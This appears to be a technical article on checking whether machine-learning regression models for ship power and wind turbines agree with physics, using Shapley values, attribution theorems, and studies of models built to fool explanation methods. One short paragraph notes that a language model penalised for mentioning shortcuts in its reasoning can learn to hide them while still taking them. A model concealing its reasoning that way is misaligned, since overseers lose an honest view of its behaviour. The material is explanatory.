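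Across the different types of data, R² ranged from 0.39 to 0.99 for the Mean Fit to Median and from 0.02 to 0.57 for the mean absolute error. On one data set with straight-line relationships, the values were 0.98 and 0.004, so the mean absolute error gave almost no information about which networks had learned the right relationships. The advantage of the Mean Fit to Median shrank as the relationships became more curved and the data noisier, because the medians themselves then moved away from the true relationships. The networks that scored best on the Mean Fit to Median usually had a low mean absolute error, though not the lowest.

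This is good evidence against relying on the ordinary error, but weaker evidence for the new measure than it appears. The Mean Fit to Median and the distance from the truth differ only in whether they compare the same learned relationships with the medians or with the true curves. A high R² therefore mostly shows that the medians were close to the true curves in these data sets. They were close partly because the researchers generated the six inputs independently of each other, leaving correlated inputs for a later study.

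### A correct model that fails

Inputs are often correlated on real ships, and an invented example shows how this can cause problems. Suppose a ship's true power is v³ + 100d, where v is the speed in knots and d is the draught in metres. The ship made half its voyages at 10 knots with a draught of 12 metres, and half at 14 knots with a draught of 8 metres. Its median speed is therefore 12 knots and its median draught 10 metres. The table compares the recorded medians with the predictions of a model that has learned the formula exactly.

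| Input under study | Median power in the records | Correct model, other input at its median | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed 10 knots | 2,200 | 2,000 | 200 |
| Speed 14 knots | 3,544 | 3,744 | 200 |
| Draught 8 metres | 3,544 | 2,528 | 1,016 |
| Draught 12 metres | 2,200 | 2,928 | 728 |

The correct model has an error of 200 on the speed curve, while a model that copies the medians has an error of zero. The medians understate the effect of speed because the ship also rode 4 metres higher on its fast voyages, which reduced the power needed by 400 units. For draught, the medians show the wrong direction, falling from 3,544 to 2,200 as the ship sits deeper, because the deep voyages were slow. In this example, sitting deeper always requires more power.

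A single model can also match all four medians and every recorded voyage. One such model predicts power from v − d alone: 2,200 when v − d is zero or less, 3,544 when it is 4 or more, and a straight line in between. Its test error and Mean Fit to Median are both zero, yet it predicts that loading the ship more heavily reduces the power needed. A naval architect would reject it on seeing its draught curve.

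The medians are wrong here for the same reason as a marginal plot. Speed and draught always changed together, so no summary of these records can show how much each contributed. Finding that out requires further voyages or domain knowledge. In their ship-power paper, Parkes and colleagues expected their measure to make no difference when the noise is regular and the inputs are unrelated, and to help most on messier data. But this example suggests that engineers should trust the measure least when the inputs are related.

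### Four searches for a ship-power model

Parkes, Sobey and Hudson had been selecting neural networks for predicting ship power partly by the relationships the networks learned since 2018. The networks' errors in 2018 were just under 10%. The 2021 study, whose call for interpretability opened this subject, automated the selection. Its data came from a large vessel with an air lubrication system, which blows small bubbles under the hull to reduce friction. The published results use the 237,962 rows recorded while the system was off. The ship rarely sailed slowly. Speeds below 16 knots covered more than half the recorded range, but each half-knot interval below 16 knots held less than 0.8% of the data.

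The researchers used a genetic algorithm, which tests many network designs, keeps and recombines the better ones, and repeats. It ran for 300 generations, with 1,000 designs in each. They compared four procedures, which differed in what the algorithm minimised and whether it could use regularisation. Regularisation discourages a network from learning needlessly complicated relationships, for example by penalising large internal weights. For each procedure, they drew the speed-power curves of five of the resulting networks and measured how far apart the curves were.

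| What the search minimised | Regularisation | Mean error | Spread between speed-power curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | Yes | 5.19% | 1.8% |
| Mean and maximum absolute error | Yes | 2.87% | 5.9% |
| Mean absolute error and Mean Fit to Median | No | 2.97% | 3.0% |
| Mean and maximum absolute error | No | 3.10% | 10% |

(The paper's text mixes up some of the procedures' labels, but its list of procedures and its conclusion make clear which result belongs to which.)

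Agreement between models does not show that they are correct. The networks from the search that minimised only the mean absolute error agreed with each other best, but they had the largest errors. Their curves were also made of nearly straight segments, although power should rise with roughly the cube of speed. Almost all the designs in the last generations of this search had a single layer of about 880 units, and the search favoured the strongest weight penalty available. Networks with such similar designs and such a strong push towards simplicity are likely to make similar mistakes.

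The other three procedures had practically the same mean error, since the differences between them were smaller than the variation within each. Their speed-power curves were smooth and bent upwards as expected. Adding the Mean Fit to Median to the search roughly halved the spread compared with using regularisation, with almost no loss of accuracy. The search also took 46 hours instead of 58. Mean errors were about 3%, but the maximum errors were still around 50% for the two procedures designed to minimise them.

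Parkes and colleagues conclude that the Mean Fit to Median produced more interpretable networks with a better fit to the true relationships. The reduced spread supports this only in part, because the search pulled every network towards the same medians, and the networks would have agreed with each other even if those medians were misleading. The medians may well have been somewhat misleading, since Parkes and colleagues note that the records also reflect piloting behaviour and the ship's routes. They report no numerical distance between the curves and the cube law, and they compare only five networks per procedure on one ship.

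Later work offers more direct support. Parkes (2021), in *The importance of error measures for machine learning regression*, found that applying the measure to ship power changed the learned relationships while the average error stayed the same. In a later journal article, Parkes, Sobey and Hudson report that ship models with errors below 2% still fail to learn consistent relationships, and that the measure makes neural networks more accurate when they extrapolate to conditions outside their training data. Better extrapolation is more convincing than consistency because it compares predictions with measured power.

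### Training a model to obey physics

Engineers who already know the cube law can build it into a model instead of checking for it afterwards. Altan, Mohammed and colleagues (2025), in *Physics-guided Neural Network-based Shaft Power Prediction for Vessels*, started from formulas for the resistance of calm water, wind and waves, and multiplied the total resistance by speed to get power. They fitted the formulas' coefficients to each ship's records. The result is a *physical baseline model*, a simple model built from known physical laws that serves as a standard of comparison. They then trained a neural network to minimise

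gap from measured power + λ · gap from the formulas' power

where λ sets how much the formulas count.

They tested the method on four cargo ships, using records from after the training period. The average percentage error was 23–36% for the formulas alone, 12–22% for an ordinary network and 11–21% for the physics-guided one. The guided network was better than the ordinary one on all four ships, but only by 0.8 to 1.5 percentage points, a difference similar to or smaller than the variation between repeated training runs. They also chose λ by its performance on the test data, which gives the guided network an unfair advantage. The formulas' large errors matter when planning an inspection, because physical knowledge may be reliable about the shape of a curve and still give a poor estimate of its height, especially when the hull is fouled.

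Adding physical formulas to the network reduced its average error on two Atlantic crossings in rough weather. On a ten-day voyage with waves up to 4 metres, the error fell from 9.7% to 7.0%. On a thirteen-day voyage by another ship, with waves up to 6 metres, it fell only from 18.5% to 17.1%. Altan and colleagues expect the formulas to help with unfamiliar weather, but acknowledge that the network's ability to extrapolate remains limited.

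*Scientific Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning for Vessel Power Prediction*, from February 2026, uses a more direct method. Before a ship enters service, its builders measure its power at several speeds in calm water. The researchers fitted a curve of the form P = cVⁿ to such sea-trial measurements for a loaded and an unloaded ship, and interpolated between the two for other draughts. The learned model only had to predict the difference between this curve and the measured power:

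predicted power = sea-trial power + learned correction

They tried this with boosted trees, an ordinary neural network and a *physics-informed* network. The physics-informed network also incurred a penalty in training when the slope of its speed curve differed from 3cV², the slope of a cubic curve. The mean absolute errors on about 4,000 randomly chosen test rows were as follows.

| Type of model | Without the sea-trial curve | With the sea-trial curve |
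|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 122 kW | 149 kW |
| Neural network | 163 kW | 219 kW |
| Physics-informed network | 144 kW | 171 kW |

Adding the physics made every model slightly worse on the ordinary test. The researchers also drew speed-power curves from 8 to 17 knots, which included speeds with no nearby data. The boosted trees' predicted power often flattened or fell at high speeds without the sea-trial curve, but rose smoothly when the curve was included.

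The paper concludes that the combined models are more reliable in sparsely sampled conditions. The conclusion is plausible, but it is based on the shape of the curves rather than on separate error figures for those conditions. A model that adds a modest correction to a rising curve will tend to produce a rising curve, whether or not its predictions there are accurate. Measurements at the missing speeds would be the strongest evidence. Parkes, Sobey and colleagues predicted a ship's power using data from other ships in its fleet, with errors of around 4% for most ships. They found that having enough data across the range of interest mattered more than knowing the ship's parameters.

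*Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Vessel Shaft Power and Fuel Consumption Prediction*, another February 2026 paper, shows that a model with sensible curves can still make large errors. It tested the network that produces a separate, readable curve for each input, trained with a penalty for departing from the same kind of resistance formulas that Altan and colleagues used. On later records from five ships, the network's mean error for shaft power was 8–11%, compared with 12–22% for a polynomial model and 10–54% for an ordinary network. But on one rough-weather voyage its fuel predictions were off by 22.6% on average, nearly always in the same direction, while a traditional model had an average signed error of 12%. On another rough voyage the network's error was 10.2%.

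The researchers attribute the difference to how the crews sailed. The ship with the smaller error slowed down as the waves grew, while the other kept an almost constant speed. The network adds up its separate curves, so it can't easily represent an effect of waves that depends on speed or draught, which the researchers list as a limitation. Each curve looked reasonable, so checking them one at a time would not have revealed the problem. An engineer would have needed to compare predictions for fast and slow ships in the same high waves.

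Physics-guided training can reward a model for following the cube law. A cubic speed curve then shows that the training worked, but it is no longer independent evidence that the model has learned how the ship behaves. An inspector would learn more by checking a relationship the training did not enforce. For a model built on a calm-water speed curve, the inspector could check whether the predicted power is higher in a headwind than in a following wind of the same strength.

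## How can the reasons behind a prediction be compared with physical law?

A speed-power curve shows how a model behaves over a range of speeds but doesn't explain any particular prediction. Suppose a model predicts that a wind turbine will produce 1,100 kW this hour, up from about 614 kW an hour ago. An attribution method might attribute an increase of about 561 kW to stronger wind and a decrease of about 76 kW to thinner air. An engineer who also has a physical formula for the turbine can apply the same method to the formula and compare the two sets of figures.

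### Explaining a number instead of a category

Many attribution methods became popular as explanations of classifiers. *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues, 2021) discourages practitioners from applying them unchanged to models that predict numbers. An image classifier produces an abstract score, so people mostly use the explanation to see which parts of the picture mattered most. A regression model's prediction usually has a unit, such as kilowatts or dollars, and its attributions can keep that unit. If a model attributes a loss of 76 kW to thinner air, an engineer can check whether that amount is plausible, which a ranking of the inputs wouldn't allow.

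The figures have this meaning only if they add up to the difference they are supposed to explain. Letzgus and colleagues call this property conservation. They point out that rescaling any set of scores can make them add up without making the individual scores right.

A classifier's explanation has a natural comparison, such as why a picture counts as a cat and not as something else. A regression model has no such comparison, so the user has to choose a *reference point*, the input values against which the method calculates the attribution. Letzgus and colleagues give the example of an auction in which two people bid 1,100 and 900 and the higher bid sets the price. Compared with a price of zero, each bidder is responsible for roughly half of the price. But if the seller would have refused any bid below 1,000, the first bidder accounts for the whole gain of 100 over that minimum and the second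 for none of it.

Attribution needs a reference point even in simple models. *Carefully choose the baseline* (2022) calls the task ill-defined without one. In a model that adds up weighted inputs, for instance, an input's contribution is its weight times the difference between its actual and reference values.

A poorly chosen reference energy can hide the physics that an inspector is looking for. Letzgus and colleagues trained networks to predict the energy needed to break a molecule into separate atoms. Chemists expect the bonds to account for most of this energy, and double bonds to account for more than single ones. With a reference energy of zero, the explanation assigned most of the energy to the atoms and made the different bonds hard to tell apart. They then retrained the network relative to the average energy per atom in molecules with only single bonds, and the expected pattern became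 clear. Both networks had learned the pattern, but an inspector who saw only the first explanation might have rejected a sound model.

### The Shapley value

The *Shapley value* comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among the players. To apply it to a model, start with every input at its reference value and switch the inputs to their actual values one at a time, recording how much the prediction changes at each switch. The changes depend on the order, so repeat this for every possible order. An input's Shapley value is its average change:

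φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! · (N − |S| − 1)! / N! ] · [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

Here N is the number of inputs and S is any set of inputs that leaves out input i. The term f(S) is the prediction with the inputs in S at their actual values and all others at their reference values. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

Suppose that a turbine's power in kilowatts is air density (kg/m³) × wind speed (m/s) cubed. At first the density was 1.2 and the speed was 8, which gives 614.4 kW. Now the density is 1.1 and the speed is 10, which gives 1,100 kW. The two inputs can be changed from their old values to their new ones in only two orders, density first or speed first.

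| Order of switching | Change from speed | Change from density |
|---|---|---|
| Speed, then density | 1,200 − 614.4 = +585.6 | 1,100 − 1,200 = −100 |
| Density, then speed | 1,100 − 563.2 = +536.8 | 563.2 − 614.4 = −51.2 |
| Average (Shapley value) | +561.2 | −75.6 |

The two averages sum to 485.6 kW, exactly the difference between the predictions.

If the reference point is instead a speed of 10 and a density of 1.2, speed gets 0, because it hasn't changed, and density gets −100. The first calculation explains why the turbine produces more than it did before, and the second why it produces less than usual for this wind. Both are correct, but an engineer who compared the −75.6 with a physical estimate of −100 would find a fault that doesn't exist. A reference point of no wind and no air would give speed and density 550 kW each, since neither produces any power without the other. That arithmetic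 is also correct, but it does little to explain a turbine's output in ordinary weather.

The Shapley value is the only method that satisfies four conditions. The shares must add up, inputs that play identical roles must get equal shares, an input that never affects the prediction must get zero, and the shares for the sum of two models must equal the sums of their shares. Exact calculation takes a lot of computation because each extra input doubles the number of sets of inputs. Letzgus and colleagues consider it infeasible for most problems with more than 15 or 20 inputs. Engineers often use approximations instead, many of them under the name SHAP.

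Other methods also produce contributions that sum to the total, but they divide it differently. *Integrated gradients* moves all the inputs together in a straight line from the reference point to their actual values, and adds up the effect of each along the way. In the turbine example, it gives 559.4 for speed and −73.8 for density. The methods differ little here, but a fair comparison between a learned model and a formula needs the same method and reference point for both.

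### A physical model for four wind turbines

Letzgus and Müller (2023) made the most direct test of such a comparison in *An XAI framework for robust and transparent data-driven wind turbine power curve models*. They used two years of records from four 2 MW turbines at one site. Removing stoppages and incomplete rows left about 50,000 ten-minute averages per turbine. They trained models on one year and tested them on the other. The inputs were wind speed, air density and turbulence intensity (the standard deviation of wind speed during the ten minutes divided by its mean).

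Letzgus and Müller based their physical baseline model on the manufacturer's power curve, which gives the expected output at each wind speed in standard conditions. A turbine produces nothing in very light wind, and its power then rises steeply until the generator reaches its limit at about 12 m/s. Above that speed, the blades turn to shed the excess. Letzgus and Müller corrected the curve for density and turbulence using an international standard. The turbulence correction averages the curve over the range of wind speeds within each ten-minute period. Gusts add more power than lulls remove where the curve bends upwards, but lulls remove more than gusts add near the generator's limit.

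They calculated Shapley values for the baseline and for each learned model, using the lowest recorded value of each input as the reference point. For each input, they then measured how closely the two sets of attributions followed each other, and combined the results:

agreement = 0.80 · R²(speed) + 0.15 · R²(density) + 0.05 · R²(turbulence)

R² measures only how closely the two sets follow a straight line, so a model that doubled every effect of density would still get a perfect score for density. Letzgus and Müller wanted the measure to reflect the pattern of the effects without penalising every departure from a simple baseline. They concede that the weights look somewhat arbitrary, but report that their findings don't depend on them.

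### Choosing a model after a few months of data

An operator of a new turbine may have only a few months of records. To simulate this, Letzgus and Müller trained models on periods from two weeks to a year and tested each on the full following year. The models included neural networks, random forests and formulas fitted separately to different ranges of wind speed. They analysed only the models that beat the physical baseline on validation data, about 91% of the total.

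Many models trained on less than six months of data then did badly over the full year. The validation rows came from the same months as the training rows, so a model trained on winter data could pass validation without being tested on summer data. Among models trained on up to three months of data, validation error had a correlation of only 0.26 with later test error. The agreement score had a correlation of −0.63, so models that agreed better with physics tended to make smaller errors. Squaring these correlations suggests that validation error accounted for about 7% of the variation in later error, and agreement for about 40%.

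This is good evidence that the physical comparison adds something when data are scarce, although the contrast probably overstates how much of the benefit comes from explanations. Models trained on three months of data would tend to have both better agreement and lower error than models trained on two weeks, which alone creates some correlation. Letzgus and Müller also recommend calculating attributions over a representative set of conditions. If that set includes weather from outside the training months, the score tests the model on conditions missing from the validation rows. Comparing only the two models' predictions in the same weather might have revealed some of the same faults, but the study didn't try it.

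Agreement on wind speed alone correlated even more strongly with later error (−0.84), while agreement on turbulence correlated only weakly (−0.26). Agreement therefore seems to have predicted error mostly by identifying models that got the main effect wrong, and a one-input curve might have identified many of them too.

Some models beat the physical baseline over the entire test year when given the right two weeks of data. An operator would still have to identify those models, and validation error was a poor guide.

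### The most accurate network

On the turbine where the baseline did worst, every type of model trained on a full year of data beat the baseline on average, and nearly all captured the effect of wind speed almost perfectly. They differed mainly in what they had learned about density and turbulence. The results for the networks and the random forest are averages over ten training runs.

| Model | Test error (RMSE) | Agreement on density | Agreement on turbulence |
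|---|---|---|---|
| Physical baseline | 53.5 kW | | |
| Straight lines fitted to ranges of wind speed | 37.5 kW | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Random forest | 36.7 kW | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Polynomials fitted to ranges of wind speed | 35.9 kW | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Small neural network | 35.7 kW | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| Large neural network | 34.5 kW | 0.51 | 0.34 |

An operator choosing by test error alone would have picked one of the large networks, which had an error of 34.36 kW and an agreement score of 0.898. Wind speed supplies 0.8 of that score almost automatically, and density and turbulence together contributed only about half of the remaining 0.2. Based on their experiment with short training periods, Letzgus and Müller recommend looking for scores above 0.95.

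Three changes raised the large network's agreement score, to as much as 0.965: penalising large internal weights more heavily, removing training rows on which the physical baseline was badly wrong, and training the network only to correct the baseline's predictions. For some of the networks, the error rose only to around 35 kW, an increase of less than 2%. Removing those rows and correcting the baseline both pull the network towards the baseline, so some of the improvement in agreement was inevitable.

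A loss of less than 2% is worth accepting for protection against unfamiliar weather, but the study shows that protection only for models trained on a few months of data. It didn't test the full-year models in conditions unlike both years, so it is an extrapolation to say that the extra agreement would help them there.

It is also unclear whether the large network's departure from the baseline was an error. The models with the lowest errors agreed closely with the baseline on two of the turbines, but on the other two, including the one in the table, the models that improved most on the baseline also departed from it most. A baseline that is off by 53.5 kW clearly omits something about that turbine, and a better model has to depart from it somewhere. Engineers know that the standard turbulence correction can be too strong in some conditions and too weak in others. They have much better grounds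 to trust the effect of density, which follows directly from the energy in moving air. So a reviewer should probably worry more about the network's 0.51 for density than about its 0.34 for turbulence.

Letzgus and Müller accept that their score penalises every departure from the baseline, even one that corrects a known weakness. They suggest using the score to reject models that agree poorly with the baseline, rather than maximising it, and having an expert decide how much agreement to require. The type of model may also matter, since *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) found that models with the same predictions can have quite different attributions, especially when the models are of different types, such as a set of decision trees and a linear formula.

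*XAI for Transparent Wind Turbine Power Curve Models* (Letzgus, 2022), an earlier study of two turbines from the same site, had already found that large networks had the lowest errors and the weakest agreement with physics. It shares data with the later study, so the two results aren't independent. After publishing the later study, Letzgus and Müller found a small mistake in the baseline's turbulence correction. They report that their observations still hold, although the recalculated figures differ slightly.

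### Explaining a shortfall

Operators also want attributions once a model is in use, for example to find out why a turbine is producing less than expected. Letzgus and Müller tested this use of attributions by adding an artificial fault whose true effect they knew. They altered the records as if the turbine had been facing up to 15° away from the wind, which cuts power by up to about 10% when output is below the generator's limit. They then trained a small network on the altered records and checked how many kilowatts its attributions assigned to the misalignment.

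The attributions came much closer to the true loss when the reference point was a correctly aligned turbine in typical conditions for the same wind speed than when it was the lowest or average values of the inputs, neither of which worked well. Operators want to know why a turbine produces less than a healthy one would in the same wind, and this reference makes that comparison.

In one case from February, the turbine was producing about 40 kW above its usual curve, so the output alone gave no sign of a problem. The attributions showed a considerable loss from misalignment, offset by favourable weather. In September it was producing about 100 kW less than usual, and the attributions assigned the shortfall to the weather.

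Such a diagnosis depends on the model having learned the effect correctly. In a related point about a model of materials, *Auditing Machine-Learning Models and Their Training Data with Explainability and First-Principles Verification* (2026) states that SHAP identifies what accompanies a high value in the training data but can't establish on its own what physically causes it.

### Physical checks in other fields

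Recent engineering studies compare models with physics in several ways, though none of those described here repeats the test of whether agreement predicts later error. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) make the cleanest comparison in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*. They trained a network to forecast the Lorenz system, a simplified model of convection from 1963 that has three equations and behaves chaotically. Because the equations are known exactly, they could calculate how the real system responds to a small change in each variable. They then applied the formulas of several attribution methods to both the network and the equations.

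The sizes of the attributions for the network and the physical equations generally had correlations of 0.86 to 0.99 when matching formulas were used for both. When the formulas didn't match, the correlations fell to between 0.19 and 0.33, even though neither the network nor the equations had changed. An inspector who compared the network's Shapley values with the slopes of a physical formula could therefore report a serious disagreement that came entirely from the choice of method.

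The network's forecasts were almost perfect, with an R² of 0.9999, but its attributions often differed most from the physical ones in the regions where it forecast best. Small disturbances hardly grow in those regions, so a network can get the effect of each variable wrong and still forecast accurately. In unstable regions the forecasts were less accurate, but the network had to learn the true effects to forecast well at all. The turbine results compared different models, while Higgs and colleagues compared different situations for one model, so the findings don't contradict each other. The findings from Higgs and colleagues suggest that engineers should also inspect a model's reasons in stable conditions, even when its errors are small.

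For real weather, the reasons behind a prediction are compared with a conventional weather model, which is itself approximate. Higgs and colleagues describe a study that traced the strengthening of the storm Xynthia to the same narrow band of moisture in both an AI model and a conventional one. In another study, the network GraphCast overestimated the effect of moisture about tenfold compared with a conventional model.

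Some studies have no physical model at all. In *Multistep and Multivariate Time Series Explainability with GradientSHAP*, Southam, Fan and Li (2026) used a SHAP method that averages over many reference points to explain a network that forecasts wind power a day ahead. They judged that the reasons behind its forecasts largely matched how wind power behaves, but acknowledged that this relied on expert knowledge, which limits how widely others can use the approach. The study also had no baseline or score, so it is hard to say what result would have counted as a failure.

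A close match with physical law can also be less informative than it looks. *Neural Networks as Physics-Consistent Surrogates* (2025) reports a strong overlap between a network's attributions and the known law for a rubber-like material. The network's only input was the amount of stretch, so any method whose attributions sum to the change in predicted stress must assign all of that change to stretch. The test therefore amounts to comparing the network's stress curve with the one given by the law. In *Integrating Physics and Data-Driven Approaches* (2025), the attributions for a turbine model followed the familiar S-shaped power curve, but the model contained a physical formula that supplied this shape.

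Engineers can also check whether the predictions themselves are physically realistic, without examining the reasons behind them. *Do Better Scores Mean Better Physics?* (Chakraborty and Chen, 2026) compared networks that forecast the air flow around a wing section. One network had a lower velocity error than the reference network (about 10% against 12%) but a higher error in the energy of the flow's fluctuations (about 66% against 53%). Another cut the velocity error to 8% with almost no change in the energy error, so better accuracy doesn't always come with less physical realism. The results come from a single wing section.

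Where engineers can state their knowledge as rules, software can sometimes check whether a model obeys them for every possible input. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (Kumar, 2026) does this for models that predict whether the ground will slide sideways in an earthquake. The models are classifiers that calculate a numerical risk score, and one rule was that stronger shaking must never lower this score. Another was that the model must not predict sliding where the groundwater is more than 5 metres deep. Models built from decision trees divide the inputs into a finite number of regions, each with a constant output, so a solver can either find a case that breaks a rule or prove that none exists.

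The most accurate type of model reached 82.5% but broke all four of Kumar's rules. An additive model that had to respect the expected direction of every input satisfied three of them, but its accuracy was only 67.2%. None of the 33 versions Kumar tried both followed every rule and exceeded 80%. This loss of accuracy is far larger than that of the wind-turbine networks. One possible reason is that all 7,291 sites came from a single earthquake, so the strength of the shaking may have indicated where a site was as well as how hard the ground shook.

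Kumar also calculated SHAP values for cases that broke the rules. The input responsible for the violation could rank last of the four, so an engineer who checked only the largest attributions would miss it.

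## When does an inspection mislead?

An engineer who reads only the largest attributions can miss a fault even when the explanation is correct. More careful reading would solve that problem, but it doesn't help when the explanation is about something other than what the engineer wanted to know, or when somebody has built the model to look right under inspection.

### An explanation that answers another question

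Suppose a model's power prediction includes a term for trim, 200(t − 1)² kW, where t is the tilt towards the bow in metres. The term is smallest at 1 metre and grows on either side. It is 50 kW at the ship's current trim, t = 1.5, and 800 kW at the reference point, t = −1, which is a tilt towards the stern. The Shapley value for trim is therefore −750 kW. Tilting the ship further forward, to 2 metres, would raise the term to 200 kW, adding 150 kW to the predicted power, but an engineer could easily conclude from the negative Shapley value that it would save power. The Shapley value correctly compares the ship with the reference point, but it doesn't show whether the prediction would rise or fall if the current trim changed.

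Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that the problem is general. Their main theorem covers methods that meet two conditions. The attributions must add up to the difference between the model's prediction and its prediction at the reference point, and when a model is a sum of separate functions, one per input, each input's attribution must depend only on its own function. Shapley values and integrated gradients both qualify. If the type of model is flexible enough, as most neural networks are, then for any attribution to an input and any behaviour of the prediction near the current case, whether rising, falling or flat, some model of that type has both.

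Now suppose an engineer uses only the attribution to decide whether the prediction rises or falls with trim. Let the sensitivity be the chance of recognising a falling prediction and the specificity the chance of recognising a rising one, each for the least favourable model. The theorem then gives

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin scores 0.5 on each and reaches the same total.

This is a worst-case result, so attributions might still work for the models people train in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of eight datasets. They changed one input at a time by a small amount and checked whether the prediction changed as the attributions suggested. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost all the experiments. Simpler methods that measure the slope of the prediction sometimes did much better on tabular data, but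 not on images.

One remedy is to define the question precisely and then query the model directly. In one calculation, about 20,000 predictions were enough to detect, with over 90% sensitivity, whether small changes in ten inputs could noticeably change the output, provided the model's slope had a known limit. A small network can make that many predictions very quickly. An engineer who wants to know the direction of an input's effect should therefore plot the model's output against that input instead of inferring the direction from an attribution.

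The theorem doesn't invalidate Letzgus and Müller's comparison of wind-turbine models with a physical formula. A match on one prediction would show little about how the model responds to a slightly stronger wind, but a match across a wide range of conditions is much less likely to happen by accident.

### Methods and models that disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often met conflicting explanations of the same prediction. The researchers then applied six explanation methods to the same models, including a neural network that predicted whether a criminal defendant had a high risk of reoffending. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the rankings of the network's seven inputs were negatively correlated for several defendants, so one method tended to rank low the inputs that the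 other ranked high.

Some of this disagreement is harmless. In the trim example, a slope method would give +200 kW per metre and integrated gradients would give −750 kW, and both figures are right. The methods in the study differed in roughly this way, with two slope methods agreeing closely with each other and disagreeing with integrated gradients.

Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose. Agreement between explanation methods can also mislead, because a developer can train a model to increase it. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to adjust how much the methods disagree during training.

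Explanations can also change when engineers retrain a model on the same data. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, give the example of a lender's model that uses both income and the ratio of debt to income, which are strongly correlated. Among equally accurate versions of the model, some will rely more on income and others on the ratio. Caraker and colleagues proved that, in this situation, no ranking of the inputs can be faithful to each model, stable under retraining and complete. A faithful ranking puts income first for one model and the ratio first for another, so it isn't stable. The only way to avoid this conflict is to leave the two inputs tied, which makes the ranking incomplete.

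In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had importance rankings that reversed when the model was retrained. The researchers recommend averaging the importance scores of at least 25 retrained models, which brought the rate of reversals below 1%, and reporting ties where the average can't separate two inputs. Averaging is a good way to learn what the data support, but it doesn't describe the one model the lender will use. A reviewer needs a faithful explanation of that model, plus a warning that it relies more on income than on the ratio only by an accident of training.

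Changing the type of model can also change the explanation. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* compared 93,510 pairs of classifiers that gave the same answers, and in 35.4% of them the two rankings of input features by importance had a correlation below 0.5. Part of this disagreement probably comes from differences in the underlying scores, because the classifiers had to agree only on the category. Two models that predicted the same number for every possible input would have identical Shapley values for the same reference point.

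### A correct pattern with the wrong cause

A faithful, stable explanation can still mislead a reader about the world. A ship's speed over the ground is its speed through the water plus the speed of any following current, but the engine power it needs depends only on its speed through the water. If the captain chooses that speed without regard to the current, the records will show no relationship between current and power. But a model that receives only the ground speed and the current must use both to calculate the speed through the water. At 12 knots over the ground with a following current of 2 knots, the ship moves through the water at 10 knots. If power is the cube of that speed in some unit, the ship needs 1,000 units instead of the 1,728 it would need in still water, so the current gets an attribution of −728.

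Statisticians call such an input a *suppressor*. It has no association with the outcome, but it helps the model by removing a disturbance from another input. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) lists popular attribution methods that assign importance to suppressors. Someone who read the −728 as a fact about the records would wrongly expect voyages with a following current to use less power.

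Tests of faithfulness can't catch this misreading, because the model does use the current. *Feature salience* (2026) cites evidence that measures of faithfulness even reward methods for highlighting suppressors. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, developed a method that gives suppressors less weight and outperformed other methods at this on a benchmark. Whether that is an improvement depends on the purpose. A scientist looking for what goes along with high power would want the explanation to leave out the current, while an inspector checking the model's arithmetic would want to see the −728.

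As Xin, Hooker and Huang (2024) explain in *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning*, a partial dependence curve shows the causal effect of an input only if, roughly, the model's other inputs account for every common cause of that input and the outcome, and include nothing that the input itself causes. Operating records seldom guarantee this. An inspector can still use the curve to find out what the model has learned, but needs other evidence before using it to decide how to run the ship.

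### Models built to pass

Like partial dependence, many attribution methods feed a model altered cases, some of which never occur in practice. *When AI Transparency Backfires*, by Huang and Hooker, gives the example of a young driver with decades of driving history. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) plotted real records of criminal defendants together with altered ones, and the two sets looked clearly different.

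A model's predictions for artificial cases are mostly guesses, even when its developer is honest. A dishonest developer can exploit these cases by building a model that behaves differently on them than on realistic ones. An explanation based on the artificial cases then describes behaviour that customers will never encounter.

Slack and colleagues disguised classifiers that decided only on race or gender, then explained them with SHAP and with LIME, which fits a simple formula to a model's predictions around one case. They report that race and gender did not appear as important in the explanation of any test case.

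Xin and colleagues similarly altered a regression model that predicted insurance claims from about 100,000 policy records. The partial dependence curves for the driver's age and the vehicle's value became nearly flat, while most predictions for real policyholders stayed the same. Strong correlations between inputs made this easier, but the method also worked on simulated data in which every pair of inputs had a correlation of only 0.3. There the altered model kept its original prediction for about 92% of the rows, but its curves showed almost no effect for an input that mattered and a large effect for one that had no effect on the outcome.

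Both studies assume that the developer knows how the reviewer will probe the model and that the reviewer can't read the code. Reviewers still have some defences. Xin and colleagues found that an ICE plot showing every record exposed the disguise in their example, but a summary showing only the 10th and 90th percentiles largely hid it. Huang and Hooker recommend examining the predictions for real groups of customers, such as drivers in one age band. This is probably the better defence, because the disguise works by leaving those predictions unchanged.

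Training can also make a language model's explanations look better than its behaviour, even when nobody intends to deceive. If developers penalise a model for mentioning in its written reasoning that it took a shortcut, it can learn to leave shortcuts out of the reasoning while still taking them. A model's explanation of its answer is therefore weak evidence of what produced that answer.

### Reasons invented afterwards

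The US National Association of Insurance Commissioners has published guidance for state regulators on reviewing predictive models. According to Xin and colleagues, the association expects insurers that use tree-based models to plot how each input relates to the predicted outcome and to explain the relationship rationally. This usefully makes insurers look at their models, but an expert who has already seen a curve can usually find a reason for it. If predicted power falls as a ship tilts towards the bow, a naval architect might say that the bow now meets the waves at a better angle, and if it rises, that the propeller has lost its grip on the water. Because the architect could explain either curve so easily, the explanation is little evidence that the model's curve is right.

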